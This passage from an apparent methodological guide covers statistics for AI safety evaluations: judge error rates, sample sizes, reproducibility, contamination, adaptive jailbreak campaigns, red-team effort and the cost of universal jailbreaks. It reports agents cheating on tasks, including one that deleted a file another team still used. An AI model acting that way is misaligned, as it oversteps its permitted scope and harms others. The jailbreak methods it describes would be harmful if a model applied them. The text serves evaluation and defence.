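The average gap in an earlier release, version 0.5, was 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against concluding that models have become more robust, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the releases.

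### A false-alarm rate that can't be right everywhere

The benchmark's judge is a group of language models. To measure its errors, Maple and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels for 859 replies, which came from 15 requests, 10 attacks and 12 systems. The judge missed 16.4% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. Nine people labelled the first 40 replies and agreed well on the final verdicts, but one person labelled the rest.

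If these error rates held throughout the benchmark, the formula would give

observed rate = 83.6% × a + 37.9% × (1 − a),

which is at least 37.9% whatever the true harm rate is. Yet the observed averages are 11.08% and 18.65%. Even the most effective category of attack, role-play and templates, averaged 35.7%. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged far fewer harmless replies in the benchmark than in the calibration.

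The difference can be large. On plain requests about violent crime, the judge flagged three of 192 replies (1.56%). Its false-alarm rate there was therefore at most about 1.6%, unless it also missed many harmful replies.

The likely explanation is that some replies are much easier to judge than others. The first step of the judging process counts clear refusals as safe. The calibration replies may have included fewer clear refusals and therefore more difficult cases.

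Two systems that are equally harmless can get different scores even from the same judge. Suppose the judge never flags a clear refusal but wrongly flags 37.9% of other harmless replies. System A refuses outright 90% of the time and otherwise gives harmless advice, while system B does each half of the time. Neither ever gives a harmful reply, but A scores 3.8% and B scores 19% because B refuses outright less often.

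The resilience gap may contain a similar error, since Maple and colleagues say that replies to disguised requests are harder to judge. Suppose the true harm rate is 5% with and without the disguise, and the judge catches 83.6% of harmful replies. If it wrongly flags 7% of harmless replies to plain requests and 15% of harmless replies to disguised ones, the observed rates would be 10.8% and 18.4%, very close to the reported averages. Jailbreaks work on many systems, so some of the increase is surely real, but we can't calculate how much from the published error rates.

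### Grades relative to a reference system

Maple and colleagues accept that the judge's errors make the absolute rates imprecise, but argue that the judge was stable enough for relative grades. To calculate a grade, they divide a system's rate of unsafe replies by that of a fixed reference system, the second safest of the smaller systems on plain requests. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", one between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", one from 1.5 up to 3 earns "Fair", and anything higher earns "Poor".

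Dividing a system's observed harm rate by a reference system's doesn't remove the effect of false alarms, even when the judge wrongly flags the same share of harmless replies from both. Suppose the true harm rates are 2% for the reference system and 8% for the other. The true ratio is 4, so the other system should be graded "Poor". If the judge catches 83.6% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones from either system, the observed rates are 11.5% and 15.9%. The observed ratio is then only 1.4, so the system is graded "Good", though it is still correctly ranked as more harmful than the reference.

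The top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute threshold of 0.1% unsafe replies. A system that never gave an unsafe reply would still miss the grade if the judge wrongly flagged more than one reply in a thousand.

Maple and colleagues concede that the errors may vary between systems, attacks and hazards, and that relative grades can't correct for this. Their defence seems reasonable for ranking systems whose scores are very far apart and whose replies look alike, but it is much weaker for systems with similar scores and for the grades themselves. The researchers could answer most of the objection by having people label a sample of each system's replies, then using those labels to estimate the judge's error rates on each system. They plan a larger set of human labels for the next release, and are holding back each system's results for individual hazards until they can report margins of error.

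### How many prompts a comparison needs

Even with a perfect judge, one system can beat another by luck. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between harm rates p₁ and p₂, and accepts a 5% chance of declaring one system safer when the two are equal. With separate random samples of prompts, the number needed for each system is about

n = 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

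Kaur calculates that telling 1% from 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts per system, or 4,670 if the tester doesn't decide beforehand which system should be safer. The formula gives these numbers for other pairs:

| Harm rates | Prompts per system |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 340 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 3,679 |
| 1% and 0.9% | about 116,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | about 37,000 |

By comparison, 299 prompts without a failure are enough to put an upper bound of 1% on one system's harm rate. A relative claim can therefore take over ten times as much testing as an absolute one, even though it looks more modest. Kaur finds that a suite the size of AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has only a 23% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 2,100 prompts, the chance is 59%.

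Judge errors increase the number of prompts needed to compare two systems, even when they affect both systems equally. If the judge catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, true rates of 1% and 0.5% become observed rates of 5.75% and 5.38%. The false alarms cancel on average when the two rates are compared, but they add a lot of noise. Detecting the difference then takes about 46,000 prompts per system.

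Sending both systems the same prompts can make their scores easier to compare. In the example at the beginning, system A gave 3 harmful replies to 500 prompts and system B gave 9. Only the prompts on which exactly one system failed help to distinguish them. If B also failed on the three prompts where A failed, six such prompts remain, and B did worse on all of them. Two equally safe systems would produce a result that bad for B once in 64 times. If the failures were all on different prompts, B did worse on 9 out of 12, and two equally safe systems would produce a split at least that bad for B about 7% of the time. Because the totals are 3 and 9 in both cases, testers should publish the results for each prompt, or at least the number of shared failures.

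About 1,350 prompts given to both systems would be enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% failure rate in the best case, where every prompt that makes the safer system fail also makes the other fail. More would be needed if prompts were written from the same template.

### A current ranking

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched on 1 December 2026, ranks models on 17 safety benchmarks and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Three of its results for the newest models are:

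| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The misuse columns give the chance that a jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. The last column gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

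The three models rank in the same order in all three columns. If the tests' rankings were unrelated, this would happen by chance one time in 36, so it is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend only on one choice of prompts. The evidence isn't strong, because the two misuse tests are very similar and two of the three models come from the same company.

Some gaps also take many more attempts to establish than others. By the formula above, it would take about 230 independent attempts per model to tell Astra from Neon on chemical misuse, and about 2,800 to tell Astra from Sol. The tracker's front page gives the rates without margins of error.

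The cheating scores in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) come from only 25 scenarios, which use 11 environments, with each variant run five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%. Replacing that scenario could reduce its score to zero. Small differences at the top of the ranking are therefore weak evidence that one model cheats less than another, although a single scenario can't explain the 62.8% that Faisal reports for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

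Different testers may count different things as cheating. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. AISI uses a language model to find such actions in the record of each run, and treats the rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some. Gray Swan also counts shortcuts that defeat the purpose of a task. A model's rate could therefore differ between the two tests even if it behaved the same way in both.

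Even scores for two models from the same company may not be comparable. In Gray Swan's public contest in November, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the lowest rate among 24 models. This doesn't show that Terra is safer than GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 1.4% on chemical misuse, because the contest's rate, as in 2025, counts weak attacks along with strong ones. Comparisons within the contest are fairer because participants don't know which model they are attacking.

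### Rankings that change with the attacks

The choice of attacks can reverse a ranking. In tests by Bisconti and colleagues, Grok 4 did worse than Qwen3-Max when the prompts were in prose but better when they were in verse. If a suite mixes the two forms, Qwen3-Max ranks as safer unless more than 38% of the prompts are poems. The right share of poems depends on what attackers send, or on whether the tester cares about the average attacker or the best one, and not on anything about the models.

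The MLCommons results show the same kind of change between hazards. On plain requests, the systems gave unsafe replies 14.06% of the time for both intellectual property and suicide and self-harm. With jailbreaks, the rate rose to 22.66% for intellectual property, the highest of the 11 hazards, but to only 16.05% for suicide and self-harm, the second lowest.

A system's ability also affects which attacks work on it. Maple and colleagues point out that a weak model may give a harmless reply only because it can't decode a disguised request, as may have happened with the poems. A suite full of encoded requests will therefore favour weak models, while one full of role-play may not.

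Attacks can also be unfair to a particular system. One of the eight systems in the MLCommons benchmark, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped generate the prompts for one attack. The researchers also tuned all the attacks on three models, including this one, and kept the versions that worked best. Maple and colleagues disclose this and calculate that removing the attack Qwen helped generate wouldn't change its grade. The calculation doesn't cover the tuning, which could have made every attack somewhat more effective against Qwen than against the other systems.

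Some evidence also suggests that rankings can be fairly stable. In the competition data that CAISI helped analyse, attacks transferred mainly from robust models to weaker ones, as we would expect if some models were generally harder to attack than others. Large gaps that appear across several kinds of attack are therefore probably real, but a small gap on one test suite could easily disappear on another.

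### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Before testing, write down what counts as harm, which requests matter, who the attacker is and how many tries they get. Use the same answers for both systems.
2. Read a sample of the requests and check that a helpful answer to each would really break the rule.
3. Find out whether either developer could have trained on the requests, and whether anyone used either system to write or tune the attacks.
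4. Send both systems the same requests, with the settings and filters that their users will get. If the systems need different requests, for example because they work in different languages, keep the definition of harm the same.
5. Have people label a sample of replies from each system without knowing which system wrote them. Use the labels to estimate the judge's two error rates for each system, and correct the scores if the rates differ.
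6. Report the difference between the scores with a margin of error that allows for related prompts and repeated replies. Give both absolute rates as well, since the safer of two systems may still be too dangerous to release.
7. Rank the systems again with a second judge, and again with each kind of attack left out. If the order changes, say so instead of naming a winner.
8. Measure how often each system refuses harmless requests and how well it does ordinary work, because a system that answers nothing will win any comparison based only on harmful replies.

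## What does a reproducible test guarantee?

Suppose the theatre asks its chatbot 1,000 questions and reports that the chatbot named the murderer 40 times. One critic repeats the test and gets the same 1,000 replies, word for word. Another gets different replies but a similar count, 43. A third writes new questions, uses a different judge, and also concludes that the chatbot gives away the ending about one time in 25. All three could say they had reproduced the result, but the first reproduced the outputs, the second the rate, and the third the conclusion.

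| What the critic repeats | What the critic needs | What commonly prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs | The same model, prompts, settings, software and hardware | Random choice of words, server load, different chips |
| The rate, within a stated error | The same model, prompts, settings and judge | Model updates, a new judge, settings that nobody wrote down |
| The conclusion | New prompts and a separate judge, aimed at the same question | A result that depended on one team's materials |

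A rate can stay the same while most of the replies change, and two teams can agree on a conclusion although their rates differ.

### Different replies to identical requests

A tester who wants identical replies can make the software repeat its random choices of tokens by setting a *seed*, the number used to generate those choices, or remove the randomness by setting the temperature to 0. Neither step guarantees identical replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes sending a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

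The cause is rounding. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,004, which it would round back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would change nothing. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which it would round to 1,010. The chips that run language models keep more digits, but their sums also depend on the order of addition. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects that order, so each user's reply depends slightly on how busy the server is. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token.

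Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new version took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely available program for running models, adopted the same approach. A tester who wants identical outputs at normal temperatures needs both the rewritten calculations and a fixed seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random choice of tokens and does not affect rounding.

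Different hardware can still change the replies. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a competition maths test with only 30 questions, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations, which is fewer than three questions. The variation disappeared with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers, the same model's standard deviation on a 500-question test was about one point.

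The best measurements of how reproducible safety tests are come from *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025). Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, and had a judge label every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Across the 20 combinations of seed and temperature, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got more than one label, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where seeds should make no difference, 5% to 12% still got more than one. Part of this was due to the judge, which sometimes gave the same reply different labels. Labels were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text, while requests about self-harm almost always got the same label.

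The overall rate can stay nearly the same even when individual verdicts are unreliable. For the worst model at temperature 0, the 12% comes to about 105 prompts. If each of those were equally likely to get either of two labels, independently of the others, chance would typically change the total by about five prompts, or 0.6 percentage points.

Identical outputs are most useful to an engineer tracing the cause of a particular failure, but they can be misleading as a goal for the whole test. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference altogether, on the view that variation between replies is essential to how these models behave. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) object that most jailbreak research tests models at temperature 0, while chatbots normally run at higher temperatures, where a model that looked robust may still produce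 harmful replies fairly often. In Broadwater's calibration runs, the failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. A tester who wants to know what users will receive should use the users' settings, accept that the replies will vary, and save all of them.

### Settings and judges that change the rate

Undocumented choices can change a rate much more than rounding does. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, the attack that adds a nonsense ending to each request, against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They varied details that research papers often leave out:

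| Change to the set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| The chat format supplied by a popular software library | 85% |
| Non-English characters allowed in the ending | 73% |
| Model compressed to 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A careful researcher might choose any of these set-ups. Someone who tried to reproduce a published attack success rate of 85% and got 71% could easily conclude that the original result was wrong or that the model had become safer. In another experiment, mishandling one space character reduced the attack's success by 28%.

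The choice of judge can affect results just as much. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million replies and found that the success rates of particular attacks differed by up to 25%. Even a measure of stability can depend on the judge. When Larsen replaced one judge with another, the share of prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B's label changed fell from 32% to 27.3%, although the replies were the same and the two judges agreed on 89% of them. Saving the replies also lets a later team apply the old and new judges to the same text and see how much of a difference comes from the judge.

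Researchers who state a margin of error should also specify what it covers. If an attack works on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. That interval describes what might happen with 150 new prompts from the same source. Anyone who reruns the original 150 should expect much less variation, and a result of 42% would suggest that something in the test had changed. Many papers make it hard to check whether a rerun uses the original prompts. Beyer and colleagues found studies that used 40, 50 or 100 prompts from larger collections, often with little or no explanation of which ones.

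### Models that change under the same name

A team with its own copy of a model can keep that copy unchanged for years. Most outside testers instead send requests to a company's service, and the company can alter the model, its filters or its system prompt without changing the name. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

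*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a case in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The model had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the code could not run with them in place. A person would have removed the marks, so the drop greatly overstated how much worse the code had become.

It is unclear how often such changes happen. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 observations of a code that OpenAI attaches to its replies to identify the system's configuration. The observations covered six model names over two months. None of the names referred to a stable enough configuration, even those that include a date and supposedly refer to a fixed version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports much greater stability. It checked the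 token probabilities of 189 hosted models every hour for over four months, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them and none on the other 160.

The two studies probably disagree mostly because they measured different things. A company can change its servers, which also changes the configuration code, without noticeably changing the replies. It can also add a filter that blocks certain replies without affecting the probabilities that the second study tracked. Neither study measured how often safety scores change. Both support the complaint in *Silent Updates* (2026) that the system named in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using.

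Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated an entire fairness test after a year and reached the same general conclusion with different numbers. In the test, models decided how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way under the same name in September 2026. That model still favoured founders from elite universities, but their advantage was about a fifth smaller. The successors of the other models also favoured these founders, by different amounts.

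Facchini therefore treats an audit result as a claim about the model on the date of the audit, and recommends a new audit whenever the model changes instead of at fixed intervals. Outside testers can't always tell when a model has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that companies could prove cryptographically which configuration produced a reply, or that outsiders could detect changes by regularly sending a set of probe prompts. The probes don't require the company's cooperation, but a company that knew them could tune a new version to give the old answers.

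### What others can do with a repeatable test

If others can repeat a test, they can also refute the claims based on it. Because Chouldechova and colleagues could read the requests used in an earlier jailbreak study, they could show that many of the "harmful" ones were innocent. If the earlier study had reported only success rates, the mistake would probably have gone unnoticed.

Repeatability also matters for claims that a failure can happen at all. If someone reports that a system can be made to give a harmful reply, others can use the saved prompt and settings to see the failure. A prompt that works 5% of the time has to be sent 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, so one refusal is no reason to dismiss the report. If the company has since fixed the system, the failure may never appear again, but the claim about the earlier version still stands, provided the tester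 kept good enough records.

The most common use is *regression testing*, running the same prompts on each new version to see whether anything got worse. Suppose the theatre asks an updated chatbot its 1,000 questions. The old version failed on 40 and the new one fails on 26. The update fixed 22 failures and added 8, and the other 970 questions had the same outcome both times.

If the update made no real difference, each of the 30 changed questions would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like 30 tosses of a fair coin. The *exact sign test* gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8:

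p = 2 × [C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,8)] / 2^30 ≈ 0.016,

where C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 30 questions. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be luck. With a separate random set of questions for each version, the same totals would give only about 0.08.

A better total doesn't make the 8 new failures acceptable. If the 22 old failures were vague hints and the 8 new ones name the murderer outright, the update may have made things worse. The sign test can't detect this because it counts every failure equally.

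Some of the 30 changes may also be due to chance. Even if the two versions are identical, a question that the model fails half the time will appear to be fixed in a quarter of comparisons and newly broken in another quarter. The theatre should ask each version the 8 newly failed questions perhaps 20 times before anyone tries to repair the failures.

The choice of questions can make an unchanged chatbot appear to improve. Suppose the theatre collects 100 questions that each made the chatbot fail once, and the chatbot's real failure rate on each is 50%. If the theatre asks them again, it should expect about 50 failures instead of 100, even though the chatbot is the same. Developers often build test suites from past failures, so they should rerun the old version alongside the new one instead of comparing the new one with the original results.

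A regression suite finds only the faults that its prompts trigger. *AdaT²* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put eight faults into customer-service agents for an airline and eight into agents for a shop. The best of three test suites found all eight airline faults but only four of the shop faults. Another found six airline faults and one shop fault. The third found five airline faults and two shop faults, and it missed the other three airline faults mainly because few of its tests involved the rules that those faults affected.

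*Test Before You Deploy* recommends that companies building on someone else's model run such tests automatically and block an update that fails them. This is sensible, but it protects only companies that can keep using the old version while they test the new one.

### When a test repeats its mistakes

Repeating a test reduces random error but does not reduce its bias. Suppose a judge flags only a fifth of harmful replies and no harmless ones. If 5% of a system's replies are harmful, its measured harm rate will be about 1% in every rerun. Ten reruns give a more precise estimate of that 1%, which may make people more confident in the wrong number.

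A reproducible test can repeat the same scoring error on every run. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests how AI agents respond to manipulative conversations, and its fixed sets of attacks are byte-for-byte identical whenever someone rebuilds them from the same seed. It checks whether an agent leaves a database in the correct state. In 8 of its 17 scenarios, that state includes a change the agent is allowed to make. An agent that refused the attack and stopped there would not have made the change, and the test would have counted its refusal as tampering. The developers caught this and rewrote the endings so that the conversation continues to the permitted change.

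Repeating a test also doesn't widen what it covers. The prose test by Bisconti and colleagues would not reveal how badly Qwen3-Max does on poems, however often someone repeated it. Similarly, a stable score on old attacks doesn't show that a system will resist new ones.

A second team has a better chance of exposing a bias only if its materials differ from the first team's. Larsen took all 876 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, and many other studies use the same collections. If those collections contain few poems, studies that rely on them can agree closely and all overlook the problem. Agreement is more convincing when the teams used different prompt sources, attacks and methods of judging replies.

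### Public prompts and hidden ones

The easiest way to let others check a test is to publish everything, but developers can then train on the prompts. Training on test material, whether deliberate or accidental, is called *contamination*, and it can raise a score without making the system safer on other prompts. Maple and colleagues add that developers can tune a system to satisfy a published judge.

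Contamination is hard to prove. Amin Karbasi, a vice president at Cisco, told Axios in July 2026 that if everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). But they may also have built better models, or the benchmark may have become too easy. Comparing results on the public prompts with results on newly written ones doesn't settle the question if the new ones might be harder, as they might have been in Young's test of filters. A tester can avoid this problem by splitting a new suite at random and publishing only one half. The halves are equally hard apart from chance, so if a later system does much better on the published half, contamination is the likely reason.

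For the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues published the general method, the categories of attack, the scoring rules, the judge's measured error rates and an overall grade for each system. They withheld the attack prompts, the code that generates them, the names of the specific attacks, and the models and instructions that make up the judge. One reason is that the prompts could help real attackers and can't be withdrawn once published. MLCommons keeps the full records, including every reply, for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

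The arrangement makes checking possible, but everyone else has to trust the checker. The only outside check Maple and colleagues mention is a review of the attack code by one of MLCommons' member organisations. A review by an auditor with no stake in the benchmark would be more convincing.

Not publishing the prompts isn't enough to keep them secret, because a tester also has to send them to the system, and any company running that system receives a copy. This is one reason the benchmark covers only open-weight models, which let MLCommons control who stores the prompts. MLCommons still relied on a hosting company, and a change in that company's service removed two of the ten chosen systems before testing was complete.

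Only the jailbreak versions of the benchmark's 264 requests are private. The plain versions come from a practice set that MLCommons had already published. A system trained on that set might score better on the plain requests than on the jailbreak versions, which would make it look unusually vulnerable to jailbreaks. MLCommons plans to switch to its private set in a later release.

Some testers try to limit contamination by changing their suites over time. Maple and colleagues cite JBDistill, which regenerates its prompts, and SORRY-Bench, which controls access to its data and numbers each version. But new prompts may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a score from this year's set isn't directly comparable with last year's. Testers can estimate the difference by running both sets on a few models whose weights they have kept, as long as nobody trained those models on the older set.

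### Published results that MLCommons couldn't repeat

While preparing the benchmark, Maple and colleagues couldn't reproduce some of the published success rates for the attacks. One reason is that studies define success differently. Some count any reply that isn't an explicit refusal, others require a real attempt to answer, and the strictest require a reply that achieves the harmful goal. Suppose 40 of 100 replies are refusals, 35 are too vague to use and 25 are useful to a criminal. The attack's success rate is 60% by the loosest definition and 25% by the strictest.

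The models also differed. Some of the attacks were several years old and had worked on models that were easier to break, and attacks tuned to one model often do worse on others. A lower success rate on a new model therefore doesn't show that the original figure was wrong. To check that figure, MLCommons would have had to use the original model, judge and settings, if they still existed.

The names of the attacks in these failed replications are secret, so researchers outside MLCommons can't tell which published success rates to treat with caution or check whether MLCommons implemented the attacks correctly.

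### Making an adaptive attack repeatable

Some testers leave out adaptive attacks because these have no list of prompts to save beforehand. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a model that Thomson Reuters made by further training an open one. For their safety test, they froze 11,167 cases (3,867 base prompts and 7,300 fixed variations) before any of the five models answered. They excluded an adaptive jailbreak because they couldn't freeze it in the same form for every model.

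Every model in the test received identical prompts, and the researchers saved all the replies before grading them, so someone with access to the replies could grade them again with another judge. Testers should also record each model's settings, because these can affect the results. DeepSeek-V4 Pro passed 88.9% of the cases in its ordinary mode but only 81.1% with reasoning switched on.

Thomson's largest model passed 93.35% of cases with reasoning. Nobody compared the automated judge's verdicts with human ones, so it is hard to say how many of the remaining cases were truly harmful. The judge was also one of the five models under test and had written about two thirds of the base prompts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and the lack of adaptive attacks. They warn against treating the result as a general safety certification, and anyone who quotes the 93.35% should include that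 warning.

Testers can include adaptive attacks by fixing the procedure that produces the prompts, although the prompts themselves will vary. This means saving the attacker model and its instructions, the judge, the list of harmful goals and the feedback that the attacker receives. The attacker should preferably be an open-weight model, because a company might update a hosted one between runs. Testers also need to fix a budget, such as 500 queries per goal, and a stopping rule, such as stopping at the first success that a person confirms or when the budget runs out. Without a stopping rule, a team that expects to succeed may continue for longer.

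Beyer and colleagues argue that comparisons between attacks should hold either the budget or the success rate constant. Researchers can measure a budget in queries, computing time or money, and the choice can affect which attack looks better. Sending thousands of cheap prompts may cost less than carefully preparing a single one, but a company is more likely to notice it.

A fixed procedure will still give different results each time, because one lucky idea early in a search can shape everything that follows. Testers should therefore repeat the whole campaign from a fresh start, so that each one counts as a separate trial, and report the spread. Suppose five campaigns against the same system, with the same 100 goals, succeed on 41%, 55%, 38%, 60% and 46% of them. The average is 48% and the standard deviation is about 9 points. With only five campaigns, a 95% interval for the long-run average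 runs from about 36% to 60%. A developer who ran one campaign before an update and one after it could see the rate fall from 60% to 38% and report a large improvement even if the update had no effect.

Human red-teamers are harder to reset than programs because they remember what worked. A fresh start means using new people with the same instructions, time and tools, so some of the spread in results will reflect differences in skill.

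Running a campaign five times takes five times as many queries as running it once. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share a single connection with a cap on requests. A team may therefore have to choose between repeating one campaign and trying a different kind of attack. Repeating the campaign is better for comparing two versions of a model, but a different attack is more likely to reveal a new failure.

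A frozen attacker goes out of date, as a frozen list of prompts does. Developers can train a model against a known attacker, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Later campaigns by that attacker will reveal less about how the model would fare against others. Testers can keep the old attacker to compare versions of the model, but they need to add new attackers as people invent new attacks.

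## What can a developer claim after a determined search for failures?

Suppose the theatre hires two experienced red-teamers to attack its chatbot. After about 30 hours of work each, they find a method that gets it to name the murderer in almost any play in the repertoire. The theatre can claim that breaking the chatbot took two skilled people that long, which is more time than most ticket buyers would spend, but it can't claim that the chatbot is unbreakable.

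Some developers now state their aims as effort claims, which are about how much effort it takes to find a failure. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding one take an attacker considerable time and effort.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known figures on effort come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose experts time how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply an existing public attack on the older system. The newer one took over seven hours and required a new attack. AISI puts the difference in effort at about 40-fold. It also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

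Both attacks were aimed at biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. In a talk that month, Davies gave two more comparisons from the same team:

| Comparison | Less effort | More effort |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests or biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from two companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

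How fast progress looks therefore depends on which systems and requests are compared. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the first row as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", but AISI doesn't name the two systems. If they came from different companies, some of the gap may be due to a difference between companies, which was tenfold in the last row.

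Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". Suppose an attacker's chance of success against a given system is the same in every hour of work. If one campaign against the newer system takes 42 times as long as one against the older system, the 95% interval for the true ratio of average times runs from 1.1 to about 1,600. The newer system is probably harder to break, but two campaigns can't show whether it is twice or a thousand times as hard. With five fresh teams on each system, and average times that still differed by a factor of 42, the interval would run from about 11 to 156.

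The 10 minutes also leave out the time someone else spent inventing the public attack. That is reasonable when measuring how long an attacker needs today. But by the same measure, the seven hours could fall to minutes if anyone published the new attack.

The institute's 2026 figure for GPT-5.5 is similar. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity, which worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and the institute has no figure for the released ones. OpenAI does report that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks from its other outside campaigns, but those attacks were already known.

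### Bug bounties and other searches

A *bug bounty* pays outsiders to report faults. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public one for safety problems. Anthropic's bounty for Claude Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak.

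This doesn't show that a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 takes more than 1,000 hours to find. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, 1,000 hours without a success put a 95% lower bound of about 334 hours on the average time needed. But the chance may not be the same in every hour. The participants made one attempt every 36 seconds on average, so many attempts were probably automated or quick variations on earlier ones. It also matters how the hours are divided, because one expert with 1,000 hours can learn from the first hundred, while 1,000 people with an hour each will mostly try the same obvious ideas.

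People also disagree about what counts as a break. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, based on four questions:

1. How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
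2. How many kinds of task does it work on?
3. How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
4. How easily can an attacker get hold of it?

A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero on the last question, but gets the full score once it is public. Its severity can therefore rise without any change to the model. Severity can also fall. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but it would score zero now because every scanner finds the flaw.

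OpenAI's search for failures in GPT-6 Astra was larger. Four private red-teaming firms attacked the model and its safeguards, and could see which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which include whether the jailbroken model can still do the task well. If we count the firms as four independent campaigns, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such campaign would succeed is 53%. An effort claim would also need the number of hours the firms spent, which OpenAI doesn't report.

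OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, and it added protections against them. One part of the searching used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one chip running for 23 years, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. The successful jailbreak that needed the least computing may have taken a tiny fraction of that.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the price of a successful attack directly. They work with FAR.AI, a research organisation, and collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. From these they built 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous subjects. The results from July 2026 were:

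| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

On Grok 4.5, expertise raised the share of combinations that were universal from 6% to 77%. The $58 is therefore the cost for an attacker who has the researchers' collection of techniques but does not know which ones to combine.

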